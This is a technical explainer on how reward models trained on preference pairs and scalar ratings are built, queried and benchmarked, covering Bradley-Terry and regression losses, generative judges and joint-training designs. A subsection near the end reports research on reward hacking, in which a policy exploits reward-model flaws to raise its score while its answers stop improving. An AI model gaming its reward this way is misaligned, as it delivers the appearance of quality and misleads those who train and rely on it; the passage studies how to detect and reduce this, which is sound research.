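# Inference modes of reward models trained on pairwise preferences and scalar ratings

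## What reward models learn from and how they are queried

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how favourably people would judge an AI system's output. Developers usually build one by training a language model on people's judgements of earlier outputs. Some tasks do not need a reward model, because a unit test can check code and an answer key can check a sum. No such check exists for whether a story is engaging, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why human feedback still matters.

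In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort the uses of reward models by the stage at which they are applied. When a finished language model answers a prompt, a developer can sample N outputs and keep the one the reward model ranks highest, which is called best-of-N selection. A developer assembling training data can use the reward model to score machine-written answers in bulk and keep only the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model being trained (the policy) writes an output, the reward model gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

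Best-of-N selection only requires a reward model to rank outputs for the same prompt correctly. A data filter with a fixed cut-off compares scores across prompts, so a score of 3 has to mean roughly the same thing for every prompt. Reinforcement learning usually requires a score for each individual output the policy generates. Whether a reward model can meet these requirements depends on what it learned from and how the user queries it.

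### Two kinds of label, two losses

Suppose annotators see two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Answer B gives the same explanation and adds why sunsets look red. The annotators give both answers a 3 when they rate the helpfulness of each one separately from 0 to 4, but they say B is better when they compare the two. These judgments are consistent because a five-point scale is coarse, so two answers of unequal quality can get the same rating.

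The 3s are ratings, and the verdict for B is a preference. The prompt, the two answers and the verdict together form a preference pair, in which B is the chosen output and A is the rejected one. Some preference datasets, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, also record how strong the preference is. The ratings don't show that B is better, and the preference doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

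For preference pairs the standard training loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability that people will choose one output over the other:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

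loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a half-trained model gives A a score of 3.2 and B a score of 2.9. The score of the chosen response, B, minus that of the rejected response, A, is −0.3. The function σ turns this into a probability of 0.426, and the loss is −log 0.426, or 0.854 with the natural logarithm. Training then pushes B's score up and A's down.

For ratings the usual choice is a regression loss, most simply the squared error (predicted score − human rating)². With the same scores, A contributes (3.2 − 3)² = 0.04 and B contributes (2.9 − 3)² = 0.01, an average of 0.025. Other scores for the same two answers show how far the losses can diverge:

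| Score of A | Score of B | Bradley-Terry loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.554 | 0.025 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 12.9 | 13.2 | 0.554 | 101.025 |

Swapping the two scores puts B ahead, as the annotators did, which lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. The squared error stays the same because both targets are 3. Two scores of exactly 3.0 give zero squared error, but under the Bradley-Terry loss they amount to a random guess, since σ(0) is one half. The last row adds 10 to both scores from the second row, which greatly increases the squared error but doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, because that loss depends only on the difference between the scores. It therefore doesn't fix the zero point of the scale, which is a problem when comparing scores across prompts.

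Squared error reaches its minimum when the prediction equals the rating, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap widens (it is 0.049 at a gap of 3) and never reaches zero. Training on that pair therefore always pushes toward a larger gap, even when the annotators saw only a slight difference.

### Three designs

A scalar-head model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. A developer can build one by replacing a language model's final, text-producing layers with a linear layer that has one output, as *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes. Wang and colleagues attach their linear layer to the model's internal representation of the response's last token, by which point the network has processed the whole text. To compare two responses, a developer runs the model on each and subtracts one score from the other.

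Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without adding a new layer, by raising the probability of chosen texts relative to rejected ones. A score for output y given prompt x can then be computed as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to y given x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two outputs for the same prompt.

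A scalar comparator takes the prompt and two outputs together and returns one number. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, write this number as r(q, a⁺, a⁻), for a question q with a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, and train the comparator with the loss −log σ(r(q, a⁺, a⁻)). The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, but the network produces the difference directly instead of scoring each answer separately and subtracting. If the comparator returns 0.4 for B against A, the probability that B wins is 0.599, and the loss is 0.513 if B is the preferred answer. The formula does not guarantee that swapping the two answers flips the sign of the result, so the comparator can have position bias, a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears.

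A generative reward model keeps its text output layer and writes its judgement, often after some reasoning. It reads an instruction, the prompt and one or more outputs, then writes text that ends in a score or a choice. Con-J, a judge built by Ye and colleagues, reads two answers and writes a short structured record with a rationale and the name of the better answer. To train it, they sampled several judgements for each preference pair and sorted them by whether the final choice matched the human label. They then applied DPO to contrast correct and incorrect judgements, rather than the answers themselves as in ordinary DPO, and put a small weight on plain imitation of the correct judgements.

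A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, so a program needs a rule, called the readout, to extract a usable result. The readout may copy the final score or average the scores from many sampled judgements. In one verifier that Liu, Xu and colleagues describe, it takes the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" after reasoning about an answer. Two people can therefore use the same generative reward model on the same output and get different numbers because their readouts differ.

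### Label, loss and query

The word "pairwise" causes much confusion because the literature uses it in three ways. It can describe labels that compare two outputs, a loss whose formula contains two scores, or a query that presents two outputs at once. The Bradley-Terry scalar-head model has pairwise labels and a pairwise loss, but its query is pointwise because it scores one output at a time. Ye and colleagues therefore call it the pointwise scalar model.

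*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models both by their training signal and by the input they need at inference. It also shows that preference pairs can train a generative reward model that judges one answer at a time, without human ratings. For each pair, the model writes several scored judgements of the chosen answer and several of the rejected one. A judgement of the chosen answer is rewarded if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and a judgement of the rejected answer is rewarded if its score is below the chosen answer's average. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded judgements more likely.

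| Model | Labels | Training loss or signal | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scalar head | preference pairs | −log σ(score difference) | one output |
| Rating regressor | ratings | squared error | one output |
| Scalar comparator | preference pairs | −log σ(single number) | two outputs |
| Con-J | preference pairs | DPO on written judgements | two outputs |
| PaTaRM | preference pairs | reinforcement learning on score order | one output |

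Four of the five rows start from the same kind of label but use different losses and different queries. Ratings can also be converted into pairs whenever they differ. Lambert and colleagues built some of their test pairs this way, by matching answers rated 10 with answers rated 1. Pairs can't be converted back into ratings. In the sky example, nobody could recover the two 3s from the verdict that B beats A, and the two 3s yield no pair because they are equal.

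Changing how a reward model is queried after training is harder than changing the label format before training. A model that scores single outputs can always produce a preference by subtracting one score from another. A scalar comparator cannot take a single output as input. Jian and colleagues raise the same problem with generative models built only for comparison, since using them in reinforcement learning requires converting comparisons into absolute rewards, which adds approximation error. A generative reward model is more flexible in principle because users can prompt it for a score instead of a choice, but the score may be poor if training rewarded only choices.

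### Pair accuracy and the benchmarks

The common measure for all these models is pair accuracy, the share of labelled pairs for the same prompt that a model orders as the label does. For scalar models, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) scores each pair 1 when r_chosen > r_rejected and 0 otherwise, then averages over all pairs. Random scores give 50%. The inequality is strict, so the regression model that assigns 3.0 to both sky answers fails that pair. The size of the gap does not matter. One reward model tested in *RM-Bench* gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version with one wrong word, which counts as a full success. The same model gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence, which counts as a failure against the correct sentence.

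*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges that read two outputs together by presenting each pair twice, once in each order. It counts a pair as correct if the judge picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie in the other trial. A judge that flipped a coin in each trial would pass a quarter of the pairs on average, compared with half if each pair were shown once, so two-order and one-order accuracies are different quantities.

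Four benchmarks recur in the literature on inference modes:

- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, tests whether a model scores a verified better answer above a worse one, on about 3,000 pairs in chat, safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tests mainly whether a model can find the one correct answer among four, which lowers the random baseline to 25%, and adds a section of questions with several equally valid answers.
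- RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small errors of substance and resists style, by pairing correct and incorrect answers in short, detailed and formatted versions; its "hard" score covers the pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style.
- JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from a subtly incorrect one on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

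Some of the labels behind these scores are not human preferences. JudgeBench labels answers by objective correctness because crowdworkers make mistakes on hard problems, so a model that predicted crowdworkers perfectly would still lose points. The query mode can also vary within one benchmark. For generative models on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried both having the model choose among all four answers and having it rate each separately, and reported whichever worked better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) presents the four answers to judges together in shuffled order and drops the section with several valid answers, which does not fit a single choice. Readers can therefore learn little about inference modes from a leaderboard score without knowing how the evaluators obtained it.

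RewardBench is now saturated. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the top models exceeded 95% on it, and noted that artefacts make some pairs easy to tell apart. In the mathematics section, for instance, chosen and rejected answers mark the final result with different formatting. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also describes performance on RewardBench as close to saturation. RM-Bench now leaves much less room for improvement too. The best average in the original 2024 evaluation was 70.1%, whereas *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives 96.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a scalar-head model with 8 billion parameters. Small differences between strong models on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another. Even a real difference in accuracy may not produce a better policy after training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM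 Reasoning* (2026) notes that policies optimised against reward models of similar accuracy can perform very differently.

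## Training one model on both preferences and ratings

When the annotators gave both explanations of the blue sky a 3 but preferred the second, the ratings recorded how good each explanation was, and the preference recorded a difference that the ratings missed. A developer with both kinds of label can train a model on one and then the other, add the two losses in a single training run, or teach a generative model to write both scores and choices. Collecting both kinds costs more than collecting one, so it is worthwhile only if the second kind adds information and the model can use it.

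### The same answers, labelled twice

Researchers long could not tell whether preferences or ratings made better training data, because each public dataset held only one of them and the datasets differed in their prompts, answers and quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., October 2024) made the comparison possible by publishing preferences for pairs of answers that already had ratings. Annotators first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better (strength 1), better (2) or much better (3). They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

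Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgements closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair. For example, the closest three of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. This filtering made the preferences used for training much more consistent than the raw judgements, raising weighted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.489 to 0.878.

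The strength of the preference and the gap between the two helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.90, so most of the information in a preference is already in the ratings. But in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. Conversely, 7.4% of samples show no overall preference even though the ratings differ by a point or more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreements that cancelled out in the average.

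### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Two variants use the strength, written here as m. The margin loss, which Wang and colleagues took from the Llama 2 project, subtracts m from the gap between the scores:

margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The scaled loss, which they introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss by m:

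scaled loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

| Predicted gap | Strength m | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.313 | 2.127 | 1.313 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

In the second row, the model scores the right answer higher, but by less than the annotators' preference strength, m. In the third row, it scores the wrong answer higher. The margin loss is the same in both rows because subtracting m from the score difference gives −2 each time. The scaled loss is lower in the second row, where the ordering is correct.

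The two variants also differ in the size of their slope with respect to the gap, which never exceeds 1 for the margin loss, however badly the model errs, but can approach m for the scaled loss. In the last row, the slopes are about 1.0 and 2.9. Training with the scaled loss is like showing the model a "much better" pair three times, so the clearest pairs have the most influence. Wang and colleagues expect this to reduce the effect of labelling mistakes, since annotators are more likely to get a slight preference wrong than a strong one. Neither variant determines the zero point of the scale.

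### Ratings first, then preferences

Wang and colleagues compared the losses by adding a linear output layer to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and training it in several ways. Every model in this table has a scalar head and scores one answer at a time. The regression stage uses only the helpfulness ratings.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
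| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, without prompts that overlap with RewardBench | 93.3 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on pairs made from ratings | 92.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

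Training on ratings alone works about as well as training on preferences alone, provided the loss uses the strength of the preference. Starting the scaled Bradley-Terry run from the finished regression model gives a RewardBench score of 93.7, which is 0.7 points higher than regression alone. Extrapolating the change in the model's weights between the two stages raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard at the time.

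A gain of 0.7 points is small for this benchmark. At 93% accuracy, the standard error of a simple average over its roughly 3,000 pairs is about half a point. Two models tested on the same pairs share some of that error, but the researchers don't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs. For each setting, they also evaluated up to four saved versions of the model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which biases the reported scores upward and adds noise to small differences.

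The gain from two-stage training is fragile. After publication, the maintainer of RewardBench told the researchers that 42 training prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a benchmark prompt, often just a common template. When they retrained the two-stage model without those prompts, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, which reduced its lead over the regression model from 0.7 points to 0.3. The regression model had not gone through the same removal, and the rerun can't separate the effect of the missing prompts from ordinary variation between runs.

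Replacing the preferences gives better evidence that they carry new information. The researchers converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used those pairs in the second stage, with the same starting model and loss. The model scored 92.9, so a second stage without new labels did not improve on regression. With the real preferences, it scored 93.7, or 93.3 in the rerun. A separate experiment, which trained a chat model directly with DPO, also supports this conclusion. The researchers trained one version on the real preferences and another on pairs made from the ratings. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests with responses judged by GPT-4, the first version scored 52.8 and the second 47.7.

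Still, only one of the three second-stage losses improved on regression. The ordinary loss lowered the score to 92.7, and the margin loss left it at 93.0. Data cleaning mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. Restoring the pairs on which annotators had disagreed widely lowered the two-stage model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from cleaner preference data than from a second kind of label.

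Training on preferences first and ratings second did worse than regression alone, at 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the scores. Their Bradley-Terry model gave scores between roughly −35 and 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4. An answer with a score of −20 and a rating of 3 has a squared error of 529 when the regression stage starts, and correcting errors of that size can destroy much of what the model learned earlier. Shifting and shrinking the scores before the second stage would remove the problem without changing how the model ranks any two answers, so the result is weak evidence that preferences have to come last.

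With the successful order, regression and then Bradley-Terry, users can no longer read the final model's scores as ratings. RewardBench doesn't measure this drawback. After the regression stage, a score of 3 means "mostly helpful". The Bradley-Terry stage has no term that preserves this meaning, and the final model's scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

ArmoRM, another model trained in two stages, avoids this by limiting what the second stage can change. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, ArmoRM first learns to predict several ratings for one answer. A small added network, the gating layer, then learns how to weight those predictions into a single score. The Bradley-Terry loss trains only this layer, so the individual ratings keep their scales. However, preferences can then change only the weighting, so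 preference data can't teach the model to separate two answers if no combination of the predicted ratings separates them.

### Learning from written reasons

HelpSteer2-Preference also contains the reasons annotators wrote for their preferences. Wang and colleagues used them to train a generative reward model, the Pairwise Justifier, on the same 70-billion-parameter base. The model reads a prompt and two answers, writes a comparison and ends by stating which answer is better. The researchers trained it only to imitate the human text. They included up to three justifications per pair and added a copy of each pair in the opposite order to reduce position bias.

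This model scored 88.1 on RewardBench. It scored 86.1 with one justification per pair and 86.8 without the reversed copies. Versions that wrote less scored higher. One that wrote only the final statement reached 88.4, and one that wrote only the number of the better answer reached 90.0, the best of the group. That is still 2.7 points below the scaled Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preferences.

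Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two answers at once is harder because the model has to implicitly score both answers and compare the scores. They point out that two prompted language models without this training, GPT-4o (86.7) and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (84.0), also scored lower in the same format.

That explanation doesn't account for the gap between the versions with and without reasons, since all of them read two answers together. The training loss may explain it more simply. A full justification is about 500 characters long, and imitation training rewards the model for predicting every word of it, so the verdict contributes only a tiny share of the loss. When the number is the only target, the entire loss comes from the verdict. The method was also an early one, with free-form explanations for about 6,600 pairs, and the researchers warn that other data could lead to a different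 conclusion. The result is evidence against imitating human explanations on a small dataset, but much weaker evidence against generative judges that learn from whether their verdicts are correct.

### Two heads on one network

When a model is trained on one loss and then the other, the second stage can overwrite what it learned in the first. Adding the losses avoids that, but a single output then has to fit both the ratings and the preferences. In the sky example, both answers are rated 3 and B is preferred. The regression loss is lowest when both scores are 3.0, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as B's lead over A grows. If the two losses have equal weight, their sum is lowest when A scores about 2.66 and B about 3.34. Both predicted ratings are then off by about a third of a point, and the model gives B only a 66% chance of being preferred.

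Two outputs remove the conflict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two linear heads on top of one language model and call the result SMORM. The language model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers f(x, y), its internal representation. A preference head with weights w_S turns this into one score, and a rating head with weights w_M turns it into several, one for each rated attribute. The training loss is

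−log σ(w_S · f(x, y_chosen) − w_S · f(x, y_rejected)) + ‖w_M · f(x′, y′) − ratings‖²,

averaged over the preference data in the first term and over the rating data in the second. The two terms have equal weight by default. The notation x′ and y′ marks that the rated answers need not be the ones in the preference pairs, so a developer can combine two unrelated datasets.

Each head learns only from its own labels, but both losses change the layers the heads share. If the rating loss makes the network represent correctness more clearly, the preference head can use that representation too. For the sky answers, the rating head can give both a 3 while the preference head ranks B higher.

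The trained model can score an answer in three ways. SMORM-F uses the preference head, SMORM-L takes the mean of the predicted attribute ratings, and SMORM-M averages the outputs of both heads. Suppose an answer gets 0.8 from the preference head and predicted ratings of 3.2 for helpfulness and 1.5 for verbosity. SMORM-F returns 0.8, SMORM-L returns 2.35, and SMORM-M returns a value between them. These scores are not interchangeable, because the preference head has no fixed scale. Its influence on the SMORM-M ranking therefore depends on how widely its scores spread.

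#### The theoretical argument

Zhang and colleagues back the design with two theorems. One says that, under certain assumptions, the average predicted rating r_m of an answer cannot fall too far below its preference score r_s:

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε,

where c and ε are constants. The main assumption is that preferences and ratings are positively related overall, which the correlation of 0.90 in HelpSteer2-Preference makes plausible for helpfulness. They conclude that a high preference score guarantees a decent average rating, and that this is why SMORM-F can do without the rating head at inference.

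The inequality gives only a lower bound on the average rating, so the two heads can rank answers in opposite orders. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, an answer with a preference score of 4 has an average rating of at least 1, and an answer with a preference score of 2 has an average rating of at least 0. Their actual averages could be 1.2 and 3. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss, on the grounds that this doesn't change the direction of the best weights, but that is true only for some data distributions.

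The other theorem is about statistical precision. Each labelled example gives some information about the shared weights, and adding examples of a second kind can't reduce the total. With more information, the estimated weights vary less from one training set to the next, so the predictions have a lower expected error. This is a good reason to expect joint training to help when ratings are scarce. But the theorem assumes that there is a lot of data and that one set of shared weights is right for both tasks. If preferences and ratings favour different weights, training produces a compromise between them.

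A supporting lemma links the two losses. If every predicted score is close to its true value, the differences between scores and the resulting preference probabilities are also close to their true values. The converse fails because accurate preference probabilities do not determine the zero point of the scores.

#### What the experiments found

In the main experiments Zhang and colleagues combined Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, with a smaller or differently sourced set of ratings. These are the RewardBench scores for 40,000 preference pairs and the 20,000 human-rated answers of HelpSteer2:

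| Base model | Preferences only | Joint, preference head (SMORM-F) | Ratings only | Joint, rating head (SMORM-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Both heads improve by 7 to 14 points. On RM-Bench, the Mistral model's rating head rises from 52.0, close to guessing, to 64.4. With ten times as many preference pairs and 240,000 ratings written by GPT models, the Mistral model's gains shrink to 3.5 points for the preference head and 4.4 for the rating head. These smaller gains fit the idea that joint training mainly compensates for a shortage of good data.

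In these comparisons, the joint model sees both datasets and each baseline sees only one, so any gain could come from the extra data or from the second loss. In a smaller experiment that separates the two, Zhang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 ratings into preference pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both the ratings and the pairs. The rating head scored 56.8 on RewardBench, against 51.3 with regression alone. With UltraFeedback, the GPT-rated dataset, the same procedure raised the score from 50.0 to 56.3. The second loss helped even though it added no new judgements, perhaps because it trains the model directly to rank responses.

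This seems to contradict HelpSteer2-Preference, where pairs made from ratings added nothing, but the starting points were very different. The 70-billion-parameter regression model already scored 93.0, while the 3-billion-parameter baselines scored near chance. An improvement from 51 to 57 shows that the extra loss can help when training has otherwise failed, but it is weak evidence of what the loss would do for a strong model.

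Part of the weakness of the rating heads also comes from how their outputs are combined into one score. SMORM-L takes a plain mean of all the attributes, so one more point for verbosity counts as much as one more point for correctness. Zhang and colleagues replaced the mean with an ArmoRM-style gating network that learns the weights from preference pairs. This raised the RewardBench score of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on the same two datasets, from 79.9 to 89.0. The 9-point gain is about two thirds of the 14-point gain from joint training.

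The paper's headline claim that a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms one with 70 billion is based on the same figure. The larger model, a regression model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, scored 88.8, which is 0.2 points lower. Both were trained on the same ratings, but the smaller one also had 40,000 preference pairs. The comparison shows that plentiful preferences can make up for a much smaller network, but not that joint training is better than giving the large model the same additional data.

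Adding preferences to the training data seems to make the rating head better at detecting errors of substance and less likely to predict differences in style that do not exist. Zhang and colleagues compared its predictions for the correct and incorrect answers in RM-Bench pairs that share the same style. With ratings alone, the average normalised difference in predicted helpfulness was only 0.08 in favour of the correct answer, and the difference in predicted complexity had a variance of 1.29 even though the styles matched. Joint training raised the helpfulness difference to 0.43 and reduced the variance of the complexity difference to 0.11.

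#### Resistance to reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues also claim that joint training makes a reward model harder to exploit. In reward hacking, a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to raise its score while its answers get no better or get worse. To detect this, they scored the policy's answers with a second, "gold" reward model, which had 7 billion parameters and far more training data. If the first model's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is probably hacking.

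In one test, they trained Gemma reward models on one collection of preferences and drew the policy's prompts from another. They then used best-of-N selection with N up to 405. As N increased, the gold score fell for GRM, a rival method that keeps training the reward model to generate text, but kept rising for SMORM-F and SMORM-M. Averaging two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for ratings, did worse in this test than the preference model alone, so the benefit depended on the shared layers. In a reinforcement learning test, the prompts and preferences came from the same collection. GPT-4o ranked the answers of a policy trained with SMORM-F above those of a policy trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in 75.7% of comparisons, and below them in 23.8%.

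These results are limited because the gold model is a reward model that makes its own errors, and no people judged the answers. Also, when the reward models used the stronger Mistral base and the prompts again came from a different collection, neither the ordinary Bradley-Terry model nor GRM showed clear hacking, although SMORM still achieved higher gold scores. Zhang and colleagues also report that a policy trained on the ordinary model improved only in complexity and verbosity, while one trained on SMORM-F improved in all five attributes. However, these attributes were measured with SMORM's own rating head, so the comparison is not independent.

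Joint training seems fairly insensitive to the relative weight of the two losses. With rating-loss weights from 0.01 to 10, it beat the single-loss baselines except at the extremes. At 0.01 the rating head did slightly worse than regression alone, and at 10 the preference head did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry alone.

### Writing both a score and a choice

A generative reward model doesn't need a second head, because it produces both scores and choices as text. A developer can train it on a mixture of examples, some that require a score for one output and others that require choosing the better of two. LLaVA-Critic and UnifiedReward, two reward models that handle images as well as text, learn from such mixtures. The wording of the query then determines which task the model performs.

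Reinforcement learning could also reward one judgement for both tasks. For example, the reward could deduct one point for each point of error in a written rating, and another point if the written preference is wrong. A judgement that gives both sky answers their correct rating of 3 and correctly prefers B loses no points. It loses one point if it gives B a 4, and two if it also prefers A. A single scalar head can't avoid a penalty in this case, because equal scores don't indicate which answer is better.

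A generative reward model can give response A a higher score than response B and still name B as the better one. Training on separate scoring and comparison examples includes no loss term to prevent this inconsistency. A scalar-head model cannot have this inconsistency because its preference is derived from its scores.

HelpSteer3-Preference, the larger successor to HelpSteer2-Preference, gives an idea of what the text format can achieve. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generative model to write a critique and then a score, and compared it with scalar-head models trained on the same sets of human preferences with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. "English" here means the general, science and programming subsets together.

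| Training data | RM-Bench, Bradley-Terry | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, Bradley-Terry | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The best generative model scores 84.2 on RM-Bench and the best Bradley-Terry model scores 82.4, both with training data that included the multilingual subset. Generative models score higher in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. They also handle mixed data better. Adding the multilingual subset to the English ones lowers the Bradley-Terry model's JudgeBench score by almost 5 points but raises the generative model's by nearly 2.

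Of the two best models on RM-Bench, the generative one has the higher average score. It leads the scalar-head model by 9.5 points in mathematics and 7.9 in code, but trails it by 9.0 in chat and 1.2 in safety. It also scores lower on the hard pairs, with 75.1 against 80.0. A developer who mainly needs to judge conversation would do better with the scalar-head model.

The two designs also started from different language models. The Bradley-Terry models use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues tried that base for the generative model without success and switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a smaller model that could already reason at length before answering. The generative model's advantage is concentrated in mathematics and code, as one would expect from such a base, whatever the reward-model training added. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of writing a critique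 from the effect of the base model, and it doesn't test whether adding ratings to preferences helps. A high score on RM-Bench also doesn't require text output, since Skywork's much smaller scalar-head model later scored higher.

The generative model also needs far more computation. A scalar-head model needs about as much per answer as generating one token, while Wang and colleagues estimate that one written judgement needs more than 100 times as much. Averaging the scores of 32 sampled judgements raises the best RM-Bench result from 84.2 to 85.5 and the best JudgeBench result from 75.1 to 78.6, but takes more than 3,200 times as much computation as one scalar score.

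## Scoring one output at a time

In pointwise mode, a reward model scores one output at a time, and a preference comes from comparing two scores. A scalar-head model computes its score directly. A generative model assigns a probability to every score it could write, so the user has to choose how to turn those probabilities into one number. That choice can reverse a preference.

### From an answer to a score

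Suppose a user asks a scalar-head model to score answer B to "Why is the sky blue?" A program joins the prompt and the answer into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then computes a list of numbers for each token, layer by layer. The linear layer uses only the last token's list from the final layer, called the final hidden state. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. If the hidden state were (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and the weights (0.8, 0.5, 1.7), the score would be 0.4 − 0.6 + 3.4 = 3.2. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The calculation isn't random, so the same text gets the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

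A generative model takes more steps to score an answer. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, trained one with 4 billion parameters for pointwise use, from preference pairs and without human ratings. The model first reads only the prompt and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For the sky question, the criteria might be correct physics and a clear explanation. It then reads the prompt, the rubric and one answer, and writes an analysis with a sub-score for each criterion. The analysis ends with an overall score from 0 to 10, in half-point steps, which a program extracts from the text.

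Because the rubric depends only on the prompt, every answer to that prompt is scored on the same criteria. Hu and colleagues tested this approach on Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model that they prompted without further training. On RM-Bench it scored 79.8 with no explicit rubric, 81.5 when it wrote a new rubric for each answer, and 83.0 with one shared rubric. On RewardBench the three scores were 90.0, 90.3 and 90.6. The researchers think a shared rubric helps more on RM-Bench because it has six answers to compare per prompt, while RewardBench has two. But RewardBench also leaves less room for improvement, which could explain the smaller gains there.

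Users can also prompt a generative model for scores it was not trained to give. In its comparison, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) queries every image reward model with one image at a time, including those that could compare two, because single scores are easier to use for filtering and reinforcement learning. One of them, UnifiedReward-Think, was not trained for pointwise use, so the paper prompts it for ratings.

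### From two scores to a preference

If the scalar-head model gives answer A a score of 2.9 and answer B a score of 3.2, it ranks B higher. If the model was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference also gives a probability of σ(0.3) = 0.574 that people will choose B over A. If a third answer, C, scores 2.4, the same three scores give probabilities for the other two pairs, 0.622 that A beats C and 0.690 that B beats C.

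This interpretation depends on how the model was trained. A regression model's scores predict ratings, so a gap of 0.3 means that B's predicted rating is 0.3 points higher. Applying σ to that gap gives 0.574, but regression training does not fit this result to the share of people who prefer B.

Preferences derived from fixed scores are always transitive. If B scores higher than A and A scores higher than C, then B must score higher than C. The preferences also can't depend on the order in which the user submits the answers, because the model scores each answer separately. However, fixed scores can't represent a group of people whose majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

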